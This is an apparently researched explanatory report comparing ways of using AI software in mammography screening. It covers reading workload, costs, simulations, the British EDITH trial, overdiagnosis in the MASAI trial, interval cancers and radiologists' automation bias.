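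Recalls also rose more in the German study, by 22%, than in Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD study, where adding AI to two radiologists increased them by 5%. In the ScreenTrustCAD consensus discussion, radiologists recalled under 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, while the German radiologists recalled 17%. Women's chances of a false alarm thus depend on how radiologists treat the AI's flags in the consensus discussion, as well as on the software.

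Of the 10 cancers that only the AI flagged, one was DCIS and the other nine resembled the luminal A type, which tends to have the best prognosis. Radiologists found all 13 cancers that the AI scored below 10. Four of these were triple-negative, so Lehnen and colleagues consider human readers essential. But the study included only 12 triple-negative cancers. The AI flagged 8 of them and an average radiologist would have flagged about 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

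The researchers also estimated that one average radiologist plus AI would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, and would have recalled 704 women instead of 689. Chance could explain the gain in detection, and the follow-up was too short to count interval cancers.

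## How much work does each arrangement save, and which is better?

Replacing the second reader with AI saves a little under half of the reading, almost the same as the triage used in Sweden's MASAI trial. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the two in live screening of the same population. A British trial called EDITH has begun one, but until its results are published, the choice depends on simulations with stored mammograms and on economic models.

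### Readings per 100,000 women

This table converts each study's counts to 100,000 women. The last column counts a consensus discussion as two readings because two radiologists take part.

| Arrangement | First and second readings | Consensus discussions | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading at S:t Göran (ScreenTrustCAD) | 200,000 | 7,384 | 214,800 |
| Reader replacement (ScreenTrustCAD) | 100,000 | 8,946 | 117,900 |
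| Double reading in Malmö (MASAI) | 200,000 | 3,703 | 207,400 |
| Swedish triage (MASAI) | 107,900 | 3,814 | 115,500 |
| Danish triage, first eleven months | 133,100 | no figure | no figure |
| German scenario in which nobody reads the mammograms tagged normal | 86,600 | no figure | no figure |

Reader replacement saves 45% of the total work and the Swedish triage 44%. The Danish programme saved less because it kept a second reader for a third of the mammograms. The German scenario would save the most, but it is hypothetical.

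The 1,562 additional consensus discussions that Dembrower and colleagues estimate for reader replacement would each have to take as much of the radiologists' time as 64 readings to cancel out the 100,000 readings saved. (The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues lists a 21% fall in discussions for this study, but the study's own counts show a 21% rise.)

Other programmes could see a much larger increase in arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated replacing one reader on 275,900 British and Hungarian mammograms. The share of cases going to arbitration would rise from 3.3% to 12.3%, and human workload would then fall by 30 to 45% instead of by half. In an Australian simulation that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, arbitrations quadrupled, and a stricter threshold still left twice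 as many as before. S:t Göran's increase was probably small because its radiologists already sent 7.4% of women to a discussion and the researchers had tuned the threshold on images from the same hospital.

### Why half the readings is not half the hours

Triage mostly removes second readings of mammograms that look normal, and those are the quickest to read. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Examinations tagged normal made up 59% of those in the AI group but, at those speeds, would take up about 46% of the reading time. A programme that stopped reading them would therefore cut reading time by a smaller share than it cut readings, even if radiologists read the remaining ones no more slowly than before.

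S:t Göran reported that reader replacement cut reading time by 36%, and the British simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated a 32% cut. Replacement removes one of the two human readings of every mammogram, so the saving should be closer to half. Additional consensus discussions may account for part of the gap.

Reading is also only one part of a radiologist's screening work. Vejborg estimates that one recall in Denmark's Capital Region takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings. On that estimate, the region's usual recall rate of 2.5% adds work equal to 75,000 to 125,000 readings per 100,000 women. The Danish saving of a third of readings is then only 21 to 24% of the combined work of readings and recalls, unless recalls fall too.

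ScreenTrustCAD projected about 130 fewer recalls per 100,000 women with reader replacement, and MASAI had about 150 more with triage. By the same estimate, either change equals the work of at most 7,500 readings, which is small compared with the 90,000 or more that each arrangement saves. But an increase of 2,000 recalls could use up most of the time saved.

### Do the savings show up in money?

In Sweden, the cost of the software roughly equals the value of the radiologists' time it saves. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, modelled 1,000 women who attend screening every two years from age 40 to 74. They based the procedure on the one at Linköping University Hospital, which has used Transpara since 2021 and has a second reader check only the 30% of mammograms that score 8 to 10.

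A radiologist there reads 29 examinations an hour and costs €79 an hour, so one reading costs €2.70. The hospital saves €1.89 per woman by avoiding 0.7 readings, and pays €1.90 for the AI licence. Over the women's lifetimes, screening costs were €552 per 1,000 women higher with AI than without it. They were €5,394 lower when only examinations with a score of 10 had a second reader, as in MASAI, and €8,439 lower when one radiologist and AI read every examination.

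The model nevertheless shows a total saving of €59,320 per 1,000 women and a gain of 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. Nearly all of this benefit comes from an assumption about interval cancers. Lyth and colleagues assumed that AI leaves the total number of cancers unchanged, so every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have been found before the next screen. This assumption roughly halves the interval cancer rate, for example from 0.15% to 0.08% a year in women aged 55 to 74.

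MASAI's later results don't support that assumption. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. If AI has little effect on interval cancers, most of the modelled benefit disappears, and the hospital has roughly the same costs and more free time for its radiologists. Lyth and colleagues suggest that the shortage of radiologists might justify a slightly higher cost.

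A British model gives a more favourable financial result, largely because it assumes a much higher cost per reading. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) estimates staff costs of £25.11 per reading, about ten times the Swedish figure. It estimates that AI costs £5.91 per screen, with £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for IT, governance and the staff who introduce and oversee the software. At the Swedish cost per reading, the AI would cost more than the reading it replaces.

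Hill and Roadevin simulated women invited for screening from the age of 50 and compared the four arrangements in ScreenTrustCAD.

| Compared with two radiologists | Cost per woman, lifetime | QALYs gained per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist plus AI | £31 less | 0.00019 | 1,506 instead of 1,545 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 0.00009 | 1,535 instead of 1,545 |
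| Two radiologists plus AI | £73 more | 0.00023 | 1,491 instead of 1,545 |

The health gain from replacing one reader with AI is tiny, equivalent to about 100 minutes in full health per woman. Adding AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists costs about £317,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), far above the model's £20,000 limit for good value. This counts against adding a third reader, unless the benefit of finding additional cancers is greater than in the model.

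AI alone is the best value in every run of the model, but this result relies on ScreenTrustCAD's projection for AI alone, the least certain of that study's results. The model also takes ScreenTrustCAD's 4% gain in detection for one radiologist plus AI and applies it to a country that screens every three years instead of every two. It assumes that the additional cancers are as advanced, and as often harmless, as those found by ordinary screening. Hill and Roadevin acknowledge that AI might change the rate of overdiagnosis, which would alter both the costs and the benefits.

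An earlier British model was less favourable to AI on health. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) used results from stored mammograms in which AI led to slightly fewer detected cancers. According to Lyth and colleagues, replacing a reader in this model lowered both costs and QALYs. The effect of AI on health in these models depends mainly on which detection study the economists use.

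### Three arrangements on the same Danish mammograms

The studies in the workload table involved different women, radiologists, software and thresholds, so comparing their detection rates can't show which arrangement is better. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by simulating three arrangements on the same 249,402 mammograms. These were nearly all the screening examinations from the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018, with two years of follow-up. The software was Lunit's Insight MMG, the product tested in ScreenTrustCAD.

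- **AI as first reader:** the AI's verdict replaced that of the first radiologist, and an arbitrator decided if it disagreed with the second.
- **AI as second reader:** the AI replaced the second radiologist, with the same threshold and the same rule for disagreements.
- **AI triage replacing both readers:** the AI alone cleared the women with the lowest scores and recalled those with the highest. The other half of the mammograms kept their original double reading.

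The triage in this simulation goes much further than the live programmes in Malmö and Copenhagen, where a radiologist reads every mammogram. The researchers set the triage thresholds so that triage would recall as many women as double reading and all three arrangements would save about half the readings.

| | Double reading | AI as first reader | AI as second reader | AI triage replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
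| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 6.03 | 6.09 | 5.91 | 6.14 |
| Sensitivity, in percentage points | about 74% | no clear change | −1.6 | +1.3 |
| Recall rate, in percentage points | about 2.7% | no clear change | −0.06 | unchanged by design |
| Arbitrations per 100,000 screens | baseline | +990 | +1,220 | −880 |
| Human readings | baseline | −48.8% | −48.7% | −49.7% |

Replacing the first reader worked better than replacing the second because the second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate. A programme loses more accuracy when it replaces its better reader, whether that reader goes first or second. Most earlier simulations did not report which of the two radiologists was more experienced, so their results may depend as much on who was replaced as on the software. A programme that introduces AI can also reassign the remaining reading, for example to its most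 experienced staff.

Triage did best in this simulation and also reduced arbitrations. Sossavi and colleagues list a smaller comparison from Malmö with a similar result. It used 14,772 examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a 3D image. Double reading detected 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 8.2 under triage, where AI cleared the lowest-scoring half, and 8.1 when AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Triage lowered the recall rate from 3.6% to 2.8%, while reader replacement raised it to 3.8%.

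Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of both arrangements and found that triage reduced recalls by 11%, while replacing a reader had no consistent effect. They conclude that triage is the more reliable way to save work. But only one of the five triage studies behind that figure, MASAI, tested live screening. The other four were simulations in which AI cleared some women without a human reading, so they are weak evidence on whether triage is better than replacing a reader when a radiologist still reads every mammogram in triage.

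### More cancers and many more recalls in the Netherlands

A Dutch simulation, *AI as an independent second reader in detection of clinically relevant breast cancers* (Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues, 2025), examined how recalls can change when one radiologist and AI both flag women. The researchers ran Transpara 1.7.0 on 42,236 mammograms taken between September 2016 and August 2018. They followed the women for about four years and counted 580 cancers, including 102 interval cancers and 187 diagnosed later still.

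| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial readings | 84,472 | 42,236 |
| Women recalled | 1,244 (2.9%) | 2,112 (5.0%) |
| Cancers that screening had found at the time | 291 | 282 |
| Women recalled who later had an interval cancer | no separate figure | 29 |
| Women recalled whose cancer was diagnosed later still | no separate figure | 38 |

The reported sensitivity rose by 8.4% (confidence interval 5.7 to 11.2). It includes cancers diagnosed up to four years later, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Sweden or Denmark. One radiologist plus AI missed nine of the cancers that two radiologists had found. The whole gain came from women diagnosed later, and nobody knows how many of their tumours a doctor could have confirmed at the first mammogram.

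The arrangement would recall about 2,050 more women per 100,000. On Vejborg's estimate, these extra recalls would take as much time as 62,000 to 103,000 readings, which could use up nearly all the time saved. Van Winkel and colleagues conclude that the arrangement needs effective arbitration. But arbitrators would also decide not to recall some of the women who later had cancer, so the programme could not avoid the extra recalls without losing some of the gain in sensitivity.

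*AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, a press release from Radboudumc, the hospital where the study's leaders work, claims that replacing the second reader could save several million euros a year, but gives no calculation. The Netherlands does not yet use AI in its screening programme. Radiologist Ritse Mann says this is because the national IT system isn't ready for it.

### What a simulation has to guess

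Running the AI on stored mammograms shows which ones it would have flagged, but not how radiologists would have responded. Elhakim and colleagues had no arbitration on record for many of the cases in which the AI and the remaining reader disagreed, so they simulated decisions that were as accurate as those of the region's real arbitrators. But those arbitrators had judged disagreements between two humans, and they might respond differently to a case that only the AI had flagged.

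In live screening, radiologists in the German third-reader study accepted such flags far more often than radiologists in Stockholm did. Sossavi and colleagues report that an Australian team compared methods and found that relying on past arbitration decisions underestimates AI's effect on both detection and recalls.

The guesses matter because the differences between the arrangements are small. In the Southern Danish simulation, the best and worst results differ by 0.23 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or about 57 cancers among 249,402. Many of these cancers were in women whom the AI flagged but the radiologists had cleared. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2024), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues found that the AI on its own flagged more of the region's later interval cancers than the first readers did (117 compared with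 39), but fewer of the cancers that screening had found (1,156 compared with 1,252). A simulation can count an interval cancer as detected when the AI flags it, but in real screening a radiologist also has to agree and further tests have to find the tumour.

The triage simulation avoids part of this uncertainty by recalling the highest-scoring women automatically, so no radiologist can dismiss the flag. This may be one reason it did so well. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they tested, which tends to favour the AI.

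Elhakim and colleagues therefore call for live trials. Danish guidelines don't allow AI to replace both readers, so the researchers consider replacing the first reader the feasible option. In RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*, Elhakim says work is under way to introduce AI into screening on the basis of these results.

### EDITH, the trial that compares them

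The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare reader replacement and AI triage with double reading in about 660,000 women at about 30 British screening centres. The University of Warwick and Cambridge University Hospitals run the trial. Recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

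The trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone who attends a centre on the same day gets the same arrangement. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes three groups of equal size:

- **Double reading:** two NHS readers, without AI.
- **Reader replacement:** one NHS reader, followed by the AI, which looks for cancers the reader may have missed.
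- **AI triage:** the AI first, then one reader if it rates the likelihood of cancer as low and two if it rates it as high. The readers know the AI's rating.

Disagreements about whether to recall a woman go to arbitration, and so does every mammogram to which the AI gives a very high score. In MASAI, women with such mammograms were recalled by default. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that a human expert will look at every mammogram and that at least two will make the final decisions about cancer detection. Women who opt out get ordinary double reading. For a short introductory phase after a centre joins, two experts read as usual and may also consider the AI's result.

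Each centre uses one AI system, assigned at random, for both AI groups. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, says in the NHS England announcement that her team has tested four systems for accuracy, but the announcement doesn't name them. Differences between centres could be mistaken for differences between systems, so the researchers will also run the systems on stored mammograms from the trial and compare them directly.

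The two primary outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers consider detecting one more cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI's early results. They accept up to two more recalls per 1,000, a margin they agreed with patient representatives. Across England's 2.15 million screens a year, that would mean up to 4,300 more recalls.

EDITH has 220,000 women in each group, enough to measure these differences well. At England's detection rate of 9 per 1,000, the confidence interval for a difference between two groups would be about ±0.6 cancers per 1,000, or slightly wider because the trial randomises whole clinic days. The planned analysis compares each AI group with double reading, but the data also allow a comparison of reader replacement with triage. The researchers will also record arbitrations, reading time, costs and the readers'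 behaviour, which the simulations could not measure.

The trial counts interval cancers over three years as a secondary outcome. Even at MASAI's lower two-year rate, each group would have nearly 390. If the two groups had equal numbers, the confidence interval would run from about 13% fewer to 15% more, which would rule out the 20% increase that MASAI only narrowly excluded. The trial may still be too small to confirm a 12% reduction.

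The registry entry, last edited in November 2025, lists planned recruitment from May 2026 to November 2028. The trial started half a year late, and NHS England now expects women to take part over the next three years, which would extend recruitment to late 2029. The researchers will publish detection and recall results before they have the interval cancer results. The final analysis requires a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up for every woman, so on the new schedule it can't come before the end of 2032.

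## Are the extra cancers ones that needed finding?

Finding a cancer at screening helps a woman only if it would otherwise have harmed her and earlier treatment improves her chances. The 76 additional cancers in MASAI's AI group could be dangerous tumours caught early, harmless ones, or a mixture. No test can show whether a particular woman's cancer would have stayed harmless, so researchers have to compare groups of women.

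Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm because the biopsy finds real cancer cells and doctors treat the woman for them (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). Researchers disagree about how common it is, even in ordinary screening. Wang and colleagues cite estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, while Chaltiel and Hill found some as low as 0% (*Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening vary*). According to AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, the results depend on whether researchers include DCIS, how long they follow the women, how they allow for earlier diagnosis and which total they divide by.

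### 65 more cancers in one of two similar groups

MASAI assigned women at random, so about the same number in each group should have developed cancer. But the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group.

There are three possible reasons for the surplus of 65:

- **Earlier diagnosis.** Suppose a tumour is faintly visible in 2021 but would not cause a lump until 2024. A radiologist with AI finds it in 2021, and it counts towards the AI group's total. In the control group, radiologists find the same kind of tumour at the 2023 screen, after the count has ended.
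- **Overdiagnosis.** AI helps radiologists find a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. In the control group, a similar cancer stays undiscovered.
- **Chance.** The AI group may have happened to include more women with cancer.

The calculation used earlier for MASAI's interval cancers gives a ratio of 1.18 between the two totals, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.36. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole surplus, but the true surplus could be close to zero or twice the observed 18%.

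Higher sensitivity can result from either earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis. Adding 65 detected cancers to the control group's figures would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9% (327 of 420), whether all 65 were dangerous or all were harmless.

### Which types make up the surplus

Combining the counts from Hernström and colleagues with those from Gommers and colleagues shows which types of cancer account for the difference. Each cell gives the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers.

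| Type | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ, nearly all DCIS | 68 + 7 = 75 | 45 + 4 = 49 | +26 |
| Luminal A, including a few unclassified invasive cancers | 172 + 32 = 204 | 140 + 30 = 170 | +34 |
| Non-luminal A | 98 + 43 = 141 | 77 + 59 = 136 | +5 |
| All | 338 + 82 = 420 | 262 + 93 = 355 | +65 |

Almost all the extra cancers are in situ or luminal A, the types that tend to have the best prognosis. This is consistent with overdiagnosis, because these cancers are the most likely to remain harmless. It is also consistent with earlier diagnosis, because a slow-growing tumour can be visible on mammograms for years before it causes symptoms, which leaves more time to find it early.

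The more dangerous non-luminal A cancers are better evidence of benefit. Both groups had about the same number, but radiologists found 70% of them at screening with AI and 57% without. Overdiagnosis can't easily explain this, because it would have raised the total. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3 of 100 comparisons. But the researchers did not plan this comparison, which weakens the evidence.

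The results for large tumours suggest the same thing, but less clearly. Among screening and interval cancers combined, the AI group had 82 tumours that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise locally advanced, and the control group had 96. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 37% fewer to 14% more in the AI group.

### Small tumours can be harmless or caught in time

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because dangerous tumours caught early and tumours that would never have grown are both small and confined to the breast.

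Tumour size is somewhat reassuring. Of the 58 additional invasive cancers of up to 20 mm, 45 measured between 11 and 20 mm, so AI was not mainly helping radiologists find tiny tumours.

The grades of the extra cancers are less reassuring. Grade describes how abnormal the cells look and how fast they are likely to grow. Radiologists found 100 invasive cancers of the lowest grade with AI and 67 without, so the lowest grade accounts for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. With AI, they also found 10 more of the middle grade and 6 more of the highest. Hernström and colleagues report these figures in their paper, but the only finding about grade in their abstract is that low-grade DCIS did not increase.

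They argue that about half of the additional DCIS cases were high-grade and therefore likely to become invasive, but accept that the other half, of intermediate grade, could add to overdiagnosis. DCIS also accounted for more than half of the adjusted gain in detection in Germany's PRAIM study. In Denmark, Lauritzen and colleagues found a higher share of luminal A tumours after AI was introduced.

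When MASAI's first results appeared in 2023, an expert quoted by Britain's Science Media Centre said that similar grades and subtypes in the two groups would lessen fears of overdiagnosis. In the later data, the groups were mostly similar. Luminal A tumours made up 61% of the invasive cancers found with AI and 63% of those found without it, and the lowest-grade tumours made up 37% and 31%. In situ cancers were 20% and 17% of all cancers found. But similar shares don't rule out overdiagnosis, because ordinary screening already finds some harmless cancers, and if AI increased every type by the same percentage, it would find more of those too.

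### How many interval cancers could anyone have seen?

If most of the additional cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by nearly as much as detection rose. In MASAI, detection rose by 76 cancers and interval cancers fell by 11, a drop that could be due to chance. Reviews of earlier mammograms help explain why a much larger fall was unlikely.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian programme that screened with tomosynthesis (3D mammography). Three radiologists reviewed the screening images again, knowing where each tumour was later found. The researchers then ran version 2.1 of Transpara on the same images and checked whether its highest-scoring mark was at the tumour's location.

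| What the radiologists saw at the cancer site | Interval cancers | Marked correctly by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious abnormality that the readers had missed | 8 (17%) | 5 |
| Subtle signs that would not necessarily justify a recall | 10 (22%) | 5 |
| Only non-specific signs | 9 (20%) | 5 |
| Nothing that would justify a recall | 19 (41%) | 1 |

The AI marked 16 of the 46 tumours correctly and put its main mark in the wrong place for another 11. Moshina and colleagues think AI might have helped radiologists find only the 10 correctly marked tumours in the top two rows, because a radiologist who sees little at the marked spot will probably not recall the woman. Those 10 tumours are 22% of the interval cancers (confidence interval about 12% to 36%).

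One of the eight missed tumours was a visible mass in the left breast of a 57-year-old woman in 2018. The AI marked a different spot, and doctors diagnosed an 18 mm invasive cancer of the highest grade the following year.

A Swiss review also found that most interval cancers had not been recognisable. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed 242 mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer with 90 normal ones, so the three radiologists did not know which women had developed cancer. The results cover the 119 women with interval cancers whose images the study's AI could also process. The radiologists would have sent 37 of them (31%) for further tests, but not the other 82 (69%).

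The programme had already called back 15 of those 37 women, in some cases for a biopsy, and then cleared them. An AI flag would have helped them little unless it had also changed the test results.

Subelack and colleagues also ran ProFound AI, a system made by the American company iCAD, on the mammograms. It gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the potentially missed cancers but to only 13% of the others. The researchers give the same 13% figure for women without breast cancer. They did not check whether the AI had marked the right place.

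AI can give an examination a high score without marking the tumour, so scores alone can exaggerate how many cancers it would help find. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a small American study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 10 of 18 interval cancers had an intermediate or high score, but the AI had marked the tumour in only 3. Larger studies that rely on scores alone therefore give an upper limit on what AI would achieve. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that an AI set to flag 10% of Norwegian examinations would flag 38% of the 1,812 that preceded an interval cancer. It would flag 19% of them if set to flag 3% of all examinations, which is close to a normal recall rate.

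Better software may make little difference here. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Transpara 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, giving its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7.

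These reviews suggest a limit on how many interval cancers AI could have prevented in MASAI. If it could have prevented 22% of the control group's 93, that would be about 20, or about 33 at the upper end of the Norwegian confidence interval. Most of the 76 additional cancers must then be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screen, or never.

An earlier Swedish study of stored mammograms suggests that many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at later screens. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, researchers looked at women whom two radiologists had cleared and selected the 5% with the highest AI scores. This group included 53 of 200 women who later had an interval cancer and 121 of 347 whose cancer was found at the next screen. So AI can pick out many cancers a full screening round early, but it would also have flagged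 many healthy women, and some of the 121 cancers may have been harmless.

### What the next round should show

If all the women in MASAI returned about two years later and radiologists read both groups' mammograms without AI, each explanation for the extra cancers would lead to a different prediction.

| Reason for the 65 additional cancers | Cancers found at the next screen | Advanced cancers from then on |
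|---|---|---|
| Earlier diagnosis | Fewer in the AI group | Fewer in the AI group |
| Overdiagnosis of cancers that ordinary reading never finds | About equal | About equal |
| Chance | About equal | About equal |

If radiologists again found 262 cancers in the control group at the next screen, the AI group's count would depend on how many of the 65 surplus cancers would otherwise have been found then. If all of them would have been, the count would be about 197, and MASAI is large enough to show that difference. If only half would have been, the count would be about 230, and chance could explain the gap.

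Equal totals after the second round would not prove that AI had helped anyone. Ordinary reading also finds some harmless cancers, which could account for part of the control group's catching up. If the clinic used AI for both groups at the next screen, it would find additional cancers in the control group too, including any harmless ones, and the totals would even out even if AI caused overdiagnosis. The number of advanced cancers is a better test, because overdiagnosis can't reduce it. Hernström and colleagues expect fewer interval and advanced cancers in the next round if the additional detections matter, and say that long-term follow-up has to confirm this. Second-round results do not seem to have appeared by October 2026.

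In a Mumbai trial, earlier diagnosis produced a surplus of cancers that later disappeared. The trial tested screening by clinical breast examination, in which a health worker feels for lumps. *Effect of screening by clinical breast examination on breast cancer incidence* reports 198 cancers in the screened group and 151 in the control group when screening ended, a proportionally larger surplus than MASAI's. After a median of 18 years, the counts were 640 and 655. MASAI's surplus may not disappear, because mammography also finds DCIS that nobody could feel. The Mumbai researchers could also wait for the control group to catch up after screening had stopped, whereas Swedish women continue to be invited until they are 74.

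### Why nobody has measured deaths

None of the Swedish, Danish or German studies shows whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Women often live for many years after a diagnosis, and the studies have followed them for about two years at most. Miranda Gómez, the Barcelona radiologist, told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI had not evaluated long-term outcomes.

Survival after diagnosis can't show whether the extra cancers needed finding. A woman who dies of breast cancer at 70 has survived for four years if doctors found it at 66 and for six if they found it at 64, even though she lived no longer. Overdiagnosed women also make survival look better, because their cancer would never have killed them. Researchers therefore have to count breast cancer deaths among all the women randomised to each group, using a register of causes of death.

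MASAI is too small to show whether using AI changes the number of deaths from breast cancer. If 1 in 10 of the 775 women diagnosed in the trial eventually died of the disease, split equally between the two groups, there would be about 39 deaths in each. The confidence interval would then run from 36% fewer deaths with AI to 56% more.

Even a much larger trial might not show whether the extra cancers needed finding. In the British model by Hill and Roadevin, replacing one reader with AI reduces lifetime breast cancer deaths by only 2.5%. A trial would have to follow about 3 million women for life to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women over several screening rounds is a more realistic measure, because any fall in it would come years before a fall in deaths.

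## Is the radiologist who remains still an independent check?

A second reader, however skilled, protects women only by noticing cancers that the first reader overlooks. When AI takes over part of the reading, safety depends on how often the AI and the remaining radiologist miss the same cancer, and on whether the radiologists who settle disagreements act on a correct warning.

### The chance that both readers miss a cancer

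Let m1 and m2 be the shares of cancers that the two readers miss. The chance that both miss the same cancer is:

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one reader makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both miss exactly the same cancers. As an illustration, suppose each reader misses 25% of cancers:

- **r = 0:** both miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6% of cancers.
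- **r = 0.5:** the square root is 0.1875, and half of that is about 0.094. Adding it to 0.0625 gives about 16%.
- **r = 1:** both miss 25%, so the second reading adds nothing.

Misses can be correlated even if neither reader knows what the other decided, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. Suppose that 80% of cancers are easy and each reader misses 10% of those, while 20% are hard and each reader misses 85%. Each reader again misses 25% overall, but both miss about 15% of all cancers, which corresponds to an r of almost 0.5.

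The misses of real pairs of readers seem to overlap at least this much. When British researchers planned the study reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, they assumed that each reader would find 73% of cancers and that two readers would agree on 84.5% of them, as earlier pairs had done. These figures imply an r of about 0.6. Two such readers would both miss 19% of cancers, compared with 7% if their misses were unrelated.

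Human readers also influence each other. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had recalled her. Hiding the decision lowered the odds of a recall by about 8%, with no clear effect on cancer detection. So AI only has to match the second readers that programmes actually have, who may not be fully independent.

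### A reader who sees the marks and one who does not

In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, so they and the AI could miss the same tumours only because they were hard for both to detect. In MASAI, radiologists could switch on the AI's marks for about a quarter of the mammograms. Seeing the marks could also lead a radiologist to miss a tumour that the AI missed, because an unmarked area may look safer than it is.

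The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 cancers, of which the AI misses 250. Without the AI's marks, the correlation is 0.5, as above. With them, the radiologist overlooks only 5% of the cancers the AI marked but 80% of those it missed.

| Per 1,000 cancers (illustrative) | Radiologist does not see marks | Radiologist sees marks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the radiologist | 250 | 238 |
| Missed by both the radiologist and the AI | 156 | 200 |
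| Correlation between their misses | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Flagged if either can flag a mammogram | 844 | 800 |
| Flagged if only the radiologist can | 750 | 762 |

In this example, the marks slightly improve the radiologist's performance but worsen the combined performance of the radiologist and the AI. Which effect matters depends on how the AI is used. With reader replacement, the AI's flags go to the consensus discussion whatever the radiologist decides, so marks would help little with the tumours the AI has already flagged and could lead the radiologist to miss some of the others. In MASAI, the AI's findings could lead to a recall only if a radiologist saw them and agreed, so hiding the marks would have prevented those findings from being used.

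The German software combines the two approaches. It shows the safety net's alert only after the radiologist has given a verdict, which Eisemann and colleagues argue limits automation bias. But it shows the "normal" tag before the verdict, and they acknowledge that this tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms.

### Too much trust

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

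| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

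These percentages don't show how many cancers radiologists would miss in real screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from AI. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily change the decision to recall a woman.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted the same 60 mammograms twice. They first read them without AI, then six weeks later with marks from Lunit's commercial software while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

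With the AI's marks on the screen, the readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from about 10 cancers to between 5 and 6. But on the mammograms where the AI had raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning that they cleared more of the healthy women with the marks than without them.

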